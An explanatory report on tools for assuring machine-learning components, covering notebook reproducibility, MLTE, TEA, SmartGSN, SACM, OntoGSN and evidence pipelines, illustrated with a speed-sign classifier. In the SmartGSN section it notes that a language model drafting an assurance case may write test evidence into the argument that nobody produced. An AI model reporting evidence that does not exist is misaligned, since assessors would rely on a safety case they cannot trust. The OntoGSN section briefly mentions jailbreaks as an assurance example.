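None of these studies was designed to examine notebooks written for an assurance case. Public collections include coursework and abandoned experiments, and Wang and colleagues had to replace 123 crashes in their first sample, mostly from tutorials, teaching materials and physics simulations. Shome and colleagues point out that private notebooks may have to pass code review or meet compliance rules. More careful authors probably produce better notebooks. In the 2021 study, 22% of popular notebooks had cells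 out of order, compared with 36% overall.

But even people with good reason to be careful have trouble making notebooks reproducible. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* cites an attempt to reproduce 22 notebooks from five publications, which succeeded for only three. *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes watching scientists at work and then asking them to rerun their notebooks in order. Two couldn't reproduce what they had just done. So the published figures are a poor estimate of how often an assurance notebook is wrong, but they give an assessor reason to ask how the team ran it.

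### What each remedy fixes

The simplest remedy is to restart the kernel and run every cell once, from top to bottom. Restarting clears whatever earlier runs left in memory, so the filter notebook gives 0.084%. The clean run has to come after the last edit, and it may take hours if the notebook trains a model. A clean run also leaves the fragile cell in place, so the next person who runs that cell twice will get 0.066% again. Storing the filtered images under a new name (`kept = results[...]`) prevents this, because every run of the filter then starts from the same 100,000 images.

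FlowBook, Freund and colleagues' Jupyter plugin, enforces this habit. It blocks any cell that overwrites data already read by that cell or an earlier one, and it marks outputs that may be out of date. The median delay was 26 milliseconds per cell. Marimo, another notebook program, works out which cells depend on each other and reruns them when something changes. *Plainbook* (2026) describes Marimo as free of hidden state, but Freund and colleagues disagree, because it doesn't track changes made inside an existing table. In their example, a scientist multiplies air-quality readings by 1.8, changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell, which leaves the readings at 3.33 times their original values instead of 1.85. Both publications present tools that compete with Marimo, so neither is a neutral source on it.

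A notebook that runs cleanly on the data scientist's computer may still fail on the assessor's. To avoid this, the team can pin its software by recording the exact version of Python and every library. In the 2021 study, only 12.5% of the notebooks came with a list of the libraries they needed, and installation failed for 59% of those. A container, which packages the code with its software environment, is more dependable. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) presents an automated way to build containers for published notebooks.

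Pinning the software versions doesn't protect against changes to the data. pyAC records the versions of the data and model, but two different files can end up with the name "test images v3". A hash is safer because it is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one label changes. The notebook can check the hashes of the test set and the model before it counts anything.

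Random choices need a fixed seed, the number from which the computer generates its random sequence. With the same seed and software, a notebook that picks 300 images for a label check will pick the same 300 next time. The team should choose the seed before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could try ten seeds and keep the one whose sample has the fewest wrong labels, and the notebook would still reproduce that lucky result.

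Assertions can catch errors that none of these measures prevent. In the example, `assert len(results) == 95_000` after the filter would have stopped the second run. Shome and colleagues also suggest asserting that a model's performance meets a threshold set in advance. For the sign classifier, the safety engineer would have to agree on the maximum number of dangerous misreadings before the test. If the data scientist sets the limit at 85 after seeing 80 misreadings, the assertion will pass, but it won't support the claim.

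Finally, code that several notebooks share belongs in a separate Python module with its own tests. If five notebooks each contain a copy of the code that counts dangerous misreadings, someone may correct four and forget the fifth. A module leaves only one copy to correct. A test could give that code two images, a 30 read as a 60 and a 60 read as a 30, and check that it counts exactly one dangerous misreading. Only 1.5% of the notebooks Pimentel and colleagues collected in 2019 imported anything that looked like a testing tool.

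### Bringing notebooks closer to ordinary development tools

Modules and tests are easier to write in the programs software developers use than in a notebook. *Agility in Software 2.0* (Borg, 2021) describes an attempt to combine notebooks with those programs. For a master's thesis project at Backtick Technologies, two students extended Cowait, a system for running Python programs on groups of remote computers. Their version let a notebook running in the cloud use files on the data scientist's own computer. The data scientist could then explore data in the notebook and edit the same files locally, with the usual tools for version control and finding mistakes in code.

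The students first tested the system's speed and found that files of reasonable size opened within a second under realistic network conditions. They then gave a programming task to data scientists and software developers with ML experience, who described their thoughts as they worked. The developers with a software-engineering background liked the system most because they could use familiar tools. Data scientists who were comfortable with existing cloud services were hesitant because they expected the system to be harder to use and to cause problems with collaboration.

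Borg still considers the idea promising. The study tested whether people liked working this way, not whether their results became more reliable. But it does suggest that data scientists won't necessarily welcome a software developer's tools. Some of the remedies, such as a clean run or an assertion, need no new program.

### A notebook can be reproducible and wrong

Even if the sign notebook passes every check above and gives 0.084% on any computer, the filter may still be a mistake. It removes the blurriest 5% of the test images, but the real car might discard frames above a fixed level of blur, which could be only 1% of the frames on a dry day. The test would then leave out difficult images that the classifier has to classify on the road, and every clean run of the notebook would repeat the error.

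Shome and colleagues give two other examples of silent failure. If the predictions and labels are in different orders, the notebook can calculate a believable but meaningless score. If images from the training set get into the test set, the score will be too high. A rerun can't reveal either problem unless somebody has written a check for it. The same goes for a label audit that relies on the classifier under test.

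An assessor therefore has several things to judge, and a clean run settles only the first completely.

| Question | Where to look | Does a clean run settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code produce the reported number? | A fresh run in the pinned environment | Yes |
| Are these the right data and model? | Hashes, compared with the version that will go in the car | Only if the notebook checks them |
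| Does "dangerous" mean the same in the code and the hazard analysis? | The counting code, its tests and the hazard analysis | No |
| Do the images still represent the intended roads after filtering? | Data-collection records and the car's own rule for discarding frames | No |
| Did the team choose the filter, seed and pass mark before seeing the result? | Dated versions of the notebook and test plan | No |
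| Does the written conclusion follow from the numbers? | The conclusion, the outputs and the claim | No |

The fifth question is the hardest to answer from the notebook alone. A data scientist may have tried four filters in good faith and kept the one that seemed most sensible, which also had the lowest error rate. The finished notebook contains only that filter. The assessor can ask to see the others, but it helps if the team has kept the earlier versions.

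Independent review is valuable because an outsider hasn't already accepted the team's choices. In the SMIRK project, reviewers from the partner organisations noticed that two requirements were missing, which no rerun would have shown. If the team supplies the labels, the classifier's readings and the blur scores, the assessor can also write a few lines of code to apply the filter and count the dangerous misreadings independently. This needs neither the model nor a powerful computer. It would expose the double filter, but not wrong labels or an unrepresentative test set.

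### Why a PDF isn't enough

pyAC can export a notebook as an HTML or PDF file, which is convenient for an assessor who doesn't use Python. But the export contains whatever outputs the notebook had at the time. If the data scientist exports it after running the filter twice, the assessor sees sensible code above a rate of 0.066% and has no way to restart the kernel. They also can't add an assertion or find out how many of the misreadings happened in rain.

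Careful reading is only a partial substitute for running the code. Wang and colleagues tested their diagnoses by trying to reproduce and fix 30 of the crashes. They succeeded with 20, and in two of these the original diagnosis was wrong. They say the main difficulty in diagnosing a crash without running the notebook is keeping track of the kernel's memory in one's head.

A rerunnable record includes the notebook, its modules, the data, the model and the pinned software. *Ten simple rules for writing and sharing computational analyses in Jupyter Notebooks* also recommends explaining how the parts fit together. If the data is confidential, the assessor could watch the team rerun the notebook from scratch instead of taking a copy of the data.

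The PDF export is still worth keeping. It will probably open in ten years, when the notebook may no longer run, and it preserves what the assessor saw when they accepted the evidence. The team should produce it from a clean run and include the hashes of the data and model. The assessor can then read the PDF first and rerun the notebooks that the safety claim depends on most.

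## Which other tools help ML developers state requirements, gather evidence or write the argument?

An assessor who reruns the sign notebook and gets the reported number may still not know whether the team chose the pass mark before seeing the result. MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a process and a Python library. A team using it agrees on the limits first and stores them with the tests. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLTE to address three problems.

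One problem is poor communication. Data scientists may deliver a model that is accurate enough but far too slow, because nobody told them how fast the product needs it to be. Many organisations also struggle to document what their models must achieve. Even when a requirement exists, the tools for testing models don't connect their results to it. Maffey and colleagues make this objection to deepchecks, a library of ready-made checks of a model's predictions. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees, who work on critical systems, also complained about missing requirements, which supports at least that part of the diagnosis.

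### Turning a worry into a test case

The process starts with a negotiation, a meeting between the model's developers and the people who depend on it. For the sign classifier, the safety engineer might say that the car must not speed up in a 30 zone. The engineer responsible for the car's computer might worry that readings will arrive too late. A data scientist can't test either statement as it stands.

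The team therefore rewrites each worry as a quality attribute scenario. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024) adapted these scenarios from software architecture to ML models in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*. A scenario has six parts, each of which helps define the test.

| Part of the scenario | The safety engineer's worry | Role in the test case |
|---|---|---|
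| Stimulus | An image of a speed-limit sign | Determines which test images the team needs |
| Source of the stimulus | The car's camera | Determines where the images should come from |
| Environment | Public roads in Germany, normal operation | Sets the conditions that the test must reproduce |
| Artefact | The sign classifier | Always the model under test |
| Response | A reading of the limit | Determines what to measure |
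| Response measure | Too high without a warning in fewer than 0.2% of images, with 99.99% confidence | Sets the condition for passing |

The worry about late readings becomes a similar scenario. During normal driving, the camera sends a frame to the classifier, which returns its reading within 50 milliseconds, the time between frames if the camera supplies 20 per second.

A vague requirement soon becomes obvious when you fill in the parts of the form. For example, Heyn and colleagues heard about a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions", which would leave the response measure blank. But the 0.2% still has to come from the safety engineer.

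A scenario can also look precise and lead to a poor test. In an example scenario from Brower-Sinning and colleagues, an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden must recognise them in blurry photographs as often as in sharp ones. The test compares the two sets of results using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test at a significance level of 0.05. The model presumably passes if the difference isn't significant, which is easy to achieve with few photographs. Suppose the sign classifier reads 49 of 50 sharp images correctly but only 45 of 50 blurry ones. The p-value is about 0.09, so it would pass. With ten times as many images and the same success rates, it would clearly fail. For a safety claim, the team should instead set the largest drop in accuracy it can accept and collect enough images to rule out a bigger one.

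The team records its agreements on a negotiation card, a form in the web interface. The MLTE guide to the card lists fields for the system's goals, the data, the hardware and the risks of false positives and false negatives. The sign classifier's dangerous error, a reading that is too high, doesn't fit well into either risk, but a further field covers other incorrect results. The card also has a field for how people labelled the data but none for the share of wrong labels, so the team would need to write a separate scenario for that.

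The software gives each scenario an ID when someone saves the card, and the data scientist enters this ID in the matching test case. If the safety engineer later tightens the limit from 0.2% to 0.1%, the team can use the ID to find the test that needs changing.

### Testing latency and errors

Maffey and colleagues use five terms for the parts of the evaluation. The table applies them to the two sign scenarios. Its results for latency, the time the classifier takes to return a reading, are invented.

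| Term | Meaning | Latency | Dangerous misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | A quality the model should have, with no method of testing attached | Speed | Success at the task |
| Specification | The list of properties that make the model acceptable | Includes speed | Includes success at the task |
| Measurement | A function that assesses a property | Time 10,000 readings on the car's own computer and return the longest | Compare 100,000 readings with their labels and count those that are too high without a warning |
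| Result | What the measurement produces | 43 milliseconds | 106 |
| Validator | A function that compares the result with the acceptable range | At most 50 milliseconds | At most 148 |

According to its release notes, MLTE 2.0.0 replaced specifications with test suites made up of test cases. The test suites don't include properties, and each test case links to a scenario instead. The software now calls the output of a measurement "evidence".

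The measurement can be any Python function, so the data scientist could use the notebook code that already counts dangerous misreadings. The validator's limit should be the stricter pass mark of 148 errors from Kläs and colleagues' calculation, but the data scientist could easily enter the scenario's 0.2% instead. The library only compares the measurement with the limit, so someone who understands the claim has to choose the limit.

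If the slowest of 10,000 latency readings is 43 milliseconds, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.03% of readings would exceed 50 milliseconds. This assumes that the frames are a fair sample and that the computer was as busy as it would be on the road.

Teams using MLTE test a model in two phases. In internal model testing, they compare the model with a baseline, such as the classifier in last year's car, and retrain it until it does better. They then hold a second negotiation, about qualities other than accuracy, such as latency and robustness, and test for these in system-dependent model testing. According to the MLTE user guide, both phases work the same way, except that the first usually has far fewer test cases.

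According to the guide, teams should expect several rounds of testing even in the second phase. This is sensible for software development but risky for a safety claim if every round uses the same images. A classifier exactly at the 0.2% limit passes about once in 10,000 tests. If the team tries 50 retrained versions, all at the limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 in 200. Under AMLAS, these rounds would not use the verification images.

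At the end, the library produces a report that combines the test results with parts of the negotiation card. The team can add comments. The guide's sample comment is "This model should not be used for nefarious purposes," but the safety engineer would probably learn more from a comment that only three of the rechecked labels came from foggy images.

The report is only loosely tied to a particular model, because the data scientist can type any text as the model's name and version. The team should add a hash of the model. The guide's examples save results with a `force` option, which presumably replaces an earlier result of the same name, so an assessor who wants to see failed attempts should ask the team to keep them.

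### What is known about MLTE in use

MLTE has developed much further than pyAC. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) released version 1.0 in October 2024 and version 2.0.0 in May 2025. The SEI says that early adopters and evaluators drove the changes in version 2.0.0. The Python Package Index lists version 2.7.0.

Maffey and colleagues had not evaluated MLTE with users in 2023 but planned an interview study. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues described the experience of several modelling teams in one organisation. The organisation mostly builds computer-vision and prediction models for systems in the field, and many of its models had been failing during integration, testing and operation. Developers and product owners reported that MLTE forced model developers trained as data scientists to think beyond model performance. They also said it identified more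 of the relevant requirements and caught failures during testing that would otherwise have appeared in production.

This feedback is valuable because it concerns data scientists using a tool on real projects, which studies of assurance-case tools almost never cover. But it is informal. Brower-Sinning and colleagues don't say how many people they asked or how many failures there were before and after. They were also reporting on a tool from their own institute, the SEI. The organisation blamed its failures on a lack of systematic testing, so another systematic method might have helped as much.

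MLTE's test catalogue may be especially useful to beginners. It holds examples of test code, sorted by the quality they test, and the MLTE documentation compares using it to looking up code on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The catalogue does a similar job to pyAC's collection of blueprints. MLTE comes with a sample catalogue, and each organisation is supposed to build its own.

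### Why passing every test isn't enough

Suppose the sign classifier passes both tests, with a time of 43 milliseconds and 106 dangerous misreadings. If the stakeholders were satisfied, it would be "production-ready" by the definition in MLTE's documentation, which means that it meets the defined requirements. A safety case must also show that these are the right requirements and that the tests are good enough to show that the model meets them.

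The report contains no argument that 0.2% is low enough for this car or that the two scenarios cover every dangerous error. The report would show no failure, for example, if the car obeyed a sign meant only for the motorway exit. The negotiation card does require a justification in one place, where a team that can't measure a goal directly must explain why its substitute predicts success.

A list of passed tests can also hide a problem that appears only when someone combines the results. Suppose the team adds a test case that limits wrong labels to 0.1%, and the upper bound from a random recheck is exactly 0.1%, so the test passes. The upper bound on the measured error rate is about 0.15%, which is under 0.2%, so that test passes too. But the true error rate could be as high as the sum of the two bounds, about 0.25%, so the results don't adequately support the claim. The team could write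 one measurement that adds the bounds, but first someone has to notice that they need to be added. An assurance case would make this easier to notice, because it would put both results under the same claim and explain how they support it.

Other popular ways of recording ML work help less with these tasks. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases could show that version 3 made 106 errors and version 2 made 131, but Maffey and colleagues point out that they don't capture what a score means for the system. Model cards are short documents that describe a trained model, including how well it performed on benchmarks under various conditions. Maffey and colleagues object that a card documents the model and not its evaluation. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, accept that model cards and similar documents have some use, but call them "nowhere near enough" to put ethical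 principles into practice. All of these records could still be evidence in an assurance case if someone writes the claim they support.

### A simpler way to write the argument

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform is an open-source tool that helps people write that claim. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London developed it with the University of York. It builds on the method of Burr and Leslie, who extended assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability.

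Users build the case in a graphical interface. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes three central elements: a goal claim at the top, property claims that make the goal more specific, and evidence at the bottom. A beginner can start with these three, though there are others. The platform also includes step-by-step guidance and argument patterns, and users can comment on one another's public cases.

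Suppose poorer towns replace faded signs less often. A classifier that often misreads faded signs could meet the overall 0.2% limit and still put people in those towns at greater risk. The goal claim might be that the classifier is equally safe in rich and poor towns. One property claim could be that the test images include enough signs from poor towns, and another that dangerous misreadings are no more common there than in rich towns. A data scientist could write these claims in ordinary sentences and attach the error counts for each group of towns.

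The simple structure doesn't prevent weak arguments. In the platform's own example, which the Alan Turing Institute calls incomplete, the goal is that trained professionals can explain an AI system's outputs. One property claim is that their training is sufficient, and the evidence for it is "details of user training". A description of the training can't show that it worked. To show that, someone would have to ask people who had taken it to explain some outputs.

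The platform also doesn't produce the evidence. A data scientist would count the misreadings in a notebook or with MLTE and then add the result to the case, so keeping the two consistent is still a problem.

It is hard to judge how well the platform works or how widely people use it. A case study on the UK government's website, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, describes it as simple and accessible by design. The case study cites a report on digital mental healthcare as validation of the tool and its argument patterns, but gives no user numbers. It also warns that a good assurance case needs wide involvement, which may take significant time. That is true whichever tool a team uses, and an easier diagram editor saves only a small part of that time.

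Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, propose another platform for ethical assurance cases. They borrow more from safety engineering, using STPA to work out what could go wrong. They demonstrate the platform themselves on a system that shortlists job applicants, so the case study doesn't show whether others would find it easy to use.

### Letting a language model write the draft

People who find the argument hard to write could ask a large language model (LLM) for a first draft. SmartGSN is an online tool for this from York University in Toronto, which is unrelated to the British university behind AMLAS. In *SmartGSN*, Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues (2024) say the tool is for researchers and for practitioners such as safety analysts, manufacturers and regulators.

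In SmartGSN, the user supplies a description of the system and an argument pattern in a formal notation, then chooses an LLM, either GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, to fill in the pattern's blanks and write the case as structured text. SmartGSN turns the text into a GSN diagram, which the user can correct. AdvoCATE also fills in patterns, but from structured data about the system. An LLM can work from an ordinary description, which is convenient, but it may fill a blank with something plausible that the description doesn't support.

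The published evaluation of SmartGSN tests a different function: recognising the pattern behind an existing assurance case. Odu and colleagues used cases for five systems: a collision-avoidance system for drones, an underwater robot, an infusion pump, messaging software and an AI system that predicts eye disease. The tool calculates two scores for how similar a case's wording is to a pattern's. If both reach a threshold, the LLM should report a match.

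With a threshold of 0.2, the tool found a pattern in all five cases, although it missed one of the two patterns used in the underwater robot's case. At 0.4 it no longer found the pattern for the messaging software. At 0.6 it also missed those for the infusion pump and the eye-disease system, and at 0.8 it found no patterns. The two LLMs had identical results, perhaps because Python libraries calculate the similarity scores and the LLM only compares them with the threshold.

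These results are weaker than the perfect scores at 0.2 suggest. Odu and colleagues don't describe testing a case against a pattern that its authors hadn't used. Without such tests, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored just as well. They also used only five cases, and only the eye-disease system contains a learned component.

None of this shows whether SmartGSN drafts good arguments. Odu and colleagues evaluated the drafting method in earlier work and still expect users to refine the drafts by hand. They have announced a user study. Newer LLMs may well write better drafts than the two in the tool, but a fluent draft could be harder to review because its gaps are less obvious.

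These drafting tools don't produce evidence. An LLM can write "report of a test on 100,000 labelled images" in an evidence box even if nobody has run the test, and the diagram would still look complete. An LLM that can run code might run the test itself, but the evidence would then be the test's output, and an assessor would have to check the code, data and labels as carefully as if a person had run it.

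LLMs may be more useful as critics than as writers of the argument. A team can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes, but an invented claim that nobody notices becomes part of the safety case. Odu and colleagues cite three projects that use LLMs to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. For the label audit, a useful defeater would be that the audit misses mistakes the classifier also makes.

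### The tools compared

A team could use several of these tools together, for example by testing the classifier with MLTE and writing the argument about the results in the TEA platform. Of the four tools below, only pyAC is meant both to produce evidence and to represent the argument, but it is also the only one that doesn't seem to be publicly available.

| Tool | Intended users | Links requirements to results? | Computes evidence? | Represents an argument? | Evaluation |
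|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyAC | Data scientists; assessors read the notebooks | Yes, through claims, measures and blueprints | Yes | Yes, for the ML component | One worked example by its developers |
| MLTE | Model developers, software engineers and system owners | Yes, through scenarios and test cases | Yes | No | Informal feedback from several teams in one organisation |
| TEA platform | Project teams and others with an interest in the system | Links claims to evidence that the user supplies | No | Yes | Its developers cite a report on digital mental healthcare |
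| SmartGSN | Safety analysts, manufacturers, regulators and researchers | Only as links in the diagram | No | Yes, and can draft one | Pattern recognition tested on five cases; drafting tested separately |

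## How does evidence reach the system's assurance case and stay current?

The data scientist can report 106 dangerous misreadings in 100,000 test images, but the safety engineer can't judge whether that is low enough without knowing how many test labels are wrong. The number also applies to only one version of the classifier, which the team may replace next week.

### What has to come with the number

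| Information | In the sign example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The classifier reads a limit as too high, without a warning, in fewer than 0.2% of images | The safety engineer uses the result for a claim about all misreadings |
| Versions | Hashes of the classifier, the test images, their labels and the counting code | The report describes a model that is no longer in the car |
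| Assumptions | The images are independent of one another | Many frames of the same few signs make the result look more precise than it is |
| Operating conditions | Public roads in Germany, with fog in 1% of images | Someone relies on the result in France |
| Remaining uncertainty | The measured rate could be as high as 0.15%, before allowing for wrong labels | A narrow pass looks like a comfortable one |

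A PDF report can contain all of this, which may be enough for a component that seldom changes. But after every change to the component, somebody has to reread the report to check whether it still applies. Several formats and tools therefore store the same information in a form that software can check. Both of pyAC's ways of passing evidence to a system-level tool would need something similar.

### Links that software can follow

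A GSN solution refers to a document by name. With the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an Object Management Group standard, authors can instead link the argument to a record of the artefact. A metamodel specifies which elements a model may contain and how they may connect, so tools that follow the same one can exchange assurance cases.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of package in a SACM case. Argument packages contain the claims and reasoning, artefact packages contain records of items such as test results, and terminology packages define the terms. Elements in one package can cite elements in another. In the sign case, the claim could cite a shared definition of "dangerous misreading", and the evidence could cite the exact test result. Someone would still have to check that the counting code follows the definition.

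SACM can also express uncertainty. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* explains that SACM users can argue separately for how much they trust a step, and can include counter-arguments. SACM's principal contributors wrote the article and naturally encourage people to use SACM. They admit that it had no graphical notation at the time, which made building a case tedious and error-prone, and suggest drawing the argument in GSN and converting it.

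The DEIS project used the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel (ODE), which is built on SACM, to assure systems while they run. The assurance case links to ODE models as evidence, sensor data update those models, and an algorithm periodically re-evaluates the case. For the sign classifier, one such model could track the share of driving outside Germany. If that share rose above the 0.05% that the calculation allows for, the claim would need review.

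Wei and colleagues' own tool, the Assurance Case Management Environment (ACME), is a prototype based on SACM. For each artefact, ACME stores the type of file, its location and a small program that checks its contents. One of their examples is a spreadsheet of possible faults in a sensor's power supply. The check calculates

1 − (failure rate from dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (total failure rate of the safety-related parts)

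and requires a result above 0.9. The published rows give 1 − 8.5/129, or about 0.93, with failure rates per billion hours. In these rows, error correction catches 99% of the memory faults in the microcontroller. If it caught only 90%, the 8.5 would rise to 17.5 and the result would fall to 0.86. ACME would then mark the failed evidence in the editor the next time it evaluated the case.

A safety engineer could attach a similar rule to a spreadsheet of sign results, requiring at most 148 dangerous misreadings and a hash that matches the model in the car. People would then not have to check the count and the hash by hand. The rule wouldn't detect wrong labels, and if a label check showed that 148 was too high, someone would have to change the rule.

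Wei and colleagues timed three engineers who each used a different method. For a power supply unit, the work took 505 minutes with text documents, 262 with general modelling tools and 87 with ACME. For a navigation unit, it took 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes. On the power supply, most of the time ACME saved was in verifying artefacts and evaluating the case, which took 380 minutes by hand and four with ACME. The engineer who worked by hand also skipped two steps for evaluating the case at runtime, so the difference might be larger. But only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference could come from the engineers. All three were safety-critical systems engineers, so data scientists might have a different experience.

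ACME took about four seconds to evaluate the largest set of models from Wei and colleagues' real projects, which had 5,689 elements. It ran out of memory only when they copied the models to reach 569 million elements. It can also evaluate parts of a case while a system runs. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, it checked every 50 milliseconds that the obstacle readings were within plausible ranges, though this check would miss a sensor stuck at a plausible value.

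### OntoGSN: an argument that people can query

ACME attaches checks to individual artefacts, while OntoGSN lets people query the whole argument. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) built *OntoGSN* by turning the GSN standard into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a computer can reason with. They went through the standard sentence by sentence three times and translated it into 468 assertions and 58 rules. An assurance case in this vocabulary is a graph of short statements that each link two things, such as "claim G4 is supported by the sign test report".

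A program can search the graph with a query language called SPARQL. This simplified query finds claims with no support:

```
SELECT ?goal
WHERE {
  ?goal a gsn:Goal .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?goal gsn:supportedBy ?support }
}
```

The first line inside the outer braces selects every claim. The second removes those with a subclaim or evidence beneath them. The query will find a claim about fog that the safety engineer has added but nobody has tested yet. It won't find a claim whose only support is an empty report, because it checks only that a link exists.

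Another OntoGSN query lists evidence added more than 180 days ago. Age is at best a rough guide to whether evidence is current. If the team retrained the classifier this morning, yesterday's test report is out of date, while last year's careful check of the test labels may still be valid.

OntoGSN's rules can also change the status of a claim. One of them, in simplified form, is:

```
IF   a is an assumption
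AND  a is invalid
AND  b has a as part of its context
THEN b is invalid
```

Suppose the claim about dangerous misreadings assumes that the car never leaves Germany, and fleet records show that some cars do. Once somebody marks the assumption as invalid, the rule also marks as invalid every claim that has the assumption as context, so the safety engineer doesn't have to remember which claims those are.

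OntoGSN spreads failure automatically, but not success. A claim usually needs all of its support, so a single failed assumption can undermine it, but a single sound one isn't enough to establish it. For example, the car might never leave Germany and still misread 1% of German signs. Even when every subclaim holds, somebody has to judge whether together they are enough for the claim above. Users can still choose to spread success, and one example query lets an auditor mark everything connected to a valid dataset as valid. This is convenient but risky, because people can run a bad test on a good dataset.

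A claim can also still be true when one of its assumptions fails. The classifier might read French signs well, for example. The failure shows only that the argument no longer supports the claim. OntoGSN has separate labels for "valid" and "true", but a second rule marks a claim as untrue if one of its assumptions is untrue. It is safer to treat both labels as a reason to review the claim.

OntoGSN comes with two Jupyter notebooks. In the first, users build the argument by editing a few lines of Python, such as those that set a claim's ID and text, and running the cell. Other cells connect the claim to its support or context. In the second, users load a case, run ready-made queries and get the results as ordinary Python tables. A separate program converts files from ASCE, the commercial editor, into the graph and back. A safety engineer could therefore keep the car's case in ASCE while a data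 scientist queries it from a notebook. The notebooks don't run the sign test, so the data scientist has to run it elsewhere and add the result to the argument.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues use the example of LLM robustness against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They present the example through questions that people might ask of an assurance case. Which claims does a jailbreak cast doubt on? How can the claim that a model resists attacks receive a defeater as soon as somebody files a new adversarial example? The team turned these questions into queries, but the article gives no test results from an actual LLM.

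The evaluation mostly covers the ontology. The team wrote queries for all 15 of its questions, and a reasoning program found no contradictions in a sample case. A scanner for common design mistakes found several problems, most of which the team fixed. Members of the working group behind GSN expressed interest. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues report no user study, so it isn't known whether the notebooks help people keep a case up to date. OntoGSN also doesn't check what a claim means, so it would accept "the classifier is good" as readily as the claim about 0.2%.

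### Connecting the argument to the tools that produce the evidence

Queries can find outdated evidence, but replacing it requires connecting the assurance case to the programs that train and test the model. Vanderbilt University's ALC Toolchain, designed for systems with learned components, includes both assurance cases and programs for training and testing. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues explain in *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020) that the toolchain keeps system models in a version-controlled database and automatically manages the data and files that each job produces.

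Developers connect jobs such as training and testing into a workflow. The software passes each new model to the tests and can skip jobs whose results it already has. It can also repeat the workflow until the result reaches a threshold, which is useful during development as long as the repeated runs don't use the verification images.

Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020) say in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* that boxes in a GSN argument can link directly to items in the toolchain, including test results, system models and formal proofs. A reader of the sign case could therefore go from the claim to the stored test results, not just to a written report.

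Ramakrishna and colleagues also present a generator that builds the argument. People first fill an evidence store with facts about each part of the system and the assumptions behind them. One entry for a small remote-controlled car was that the camera worked best in even light of 800 to 1,000 lumens. The generator searches the store for direct support for each claim. If it finds enough, it closes that branch of the argument. Otherwise, it uses diagrams of the car's parts and functions to break the claim into subclaims, and searches again. It can also reuse evidence from another branch.

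The developer decides what goes into the store and when the evidence is sufficient. The generator could save a lot of drawing, but it depends on the developer having already made the hardest judgements correctly. In 2020, the ALC Toolchain was still the planned platform for the generator.

The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) reruns tools when something changes. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried it on a self-parking car that uses a learned detector to spot obstacles. They wrote the argument pattern as logical rules. For example, the system is safe if its requirements are sound, its components are safe and the system as a whole passes its checks. The lowest-level rules call the tools that produce the evidence, which can run on different companies' computers.

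When the requirements change, ETB always repeats the steps that validate them and translate them into a formal specification. It repeats the checks on the detector, the route planner and the controls only if those steps produce a different result. Correcting a spelling mistake in a requirement might leave the formal specification unchanged, so the detector wouldn't need another expensive test.

In ETB, a claim succeeds when everything its rule requires has succeeded, so the result is only as reliable as the rule and the checks beneath it. Sorokin and colleagues' example code runs OpenSBT, a tool that searches simulations for dangerous situations, and records the claim as soon as the tool has delivered its files. The code doesn't check how many failures the files describe, so it would record the claim even after a run that found ten collisions. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they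 didn't establish the validity of individual claims, and they call their experience preliminary. They also had to write the rules by hand, which they found manageable for simple workflows, but a complete assurance case would need many more rules.

| System | What it does after a change | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| ACME | Reruns the checks attached to artefacts and marks failures | Working prototype, timed with three engineers |
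| OntoGSN | Marks claims whose assumptions have failed and finds gaps through queries | Public software, no reported user study |
| ALC Toolchain | Reruns training and testing workflows | Working software, demonstrated on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline |
| Assurance-case generator | Can build a new argument from the evidence store | Demonstrated on a small car, with integration into the toolchain still planned in 2020 |
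| ETB | Reruns the tools that the change affects | Working framework, with a preliminary study of a parking system |

### Retraining the sign classifier

Suppose the team adds 20,000 images of signs in fog to the training data and trains a new classifier, v4. The test images, the roads and the rest of the car stay the same, so only some of the old evidence goes out of date.

| Evidence | Still good for v4? | What software can do | What needs a person |
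|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.2% limit from the hazard analysis | Yes | Nothing to rerun | Confirm that the car uses the readings as before |
| The test images are unseen | Not certain | Look for drives that appear in both the new training data and the test set | Find out whether the team chose the new images by studying test failures |
| Number of dangerous misreadings | No | Rerun the test notebook from a clean start | Decide whether the team has used these test images too often |
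| Random recheck of the test labels | Yes | Use the hash to confirm that the labels are the same | Nothing, unless the labels have changed |
| Label audit based on the classifier's predictions | Partly | Flag images where v4 disagrees with the label | Look at the newly flagged images |
| Time per reading on the car's computer | No | Time v4 on that computer | Confirm that the test conditions were realistic |
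| Share of driving outside Germany | Yes, for now | Recalculate it from fleet records | Judge whether new signs or routes matter |
| Written conclusion | No | Insert the new numbers | Decide whether they still support the claim |

The random recheck of roughly 18,400 labels may be the most expensive item, but its results remain valid after the classifier is retrained because it measures the labels, not the classifier.

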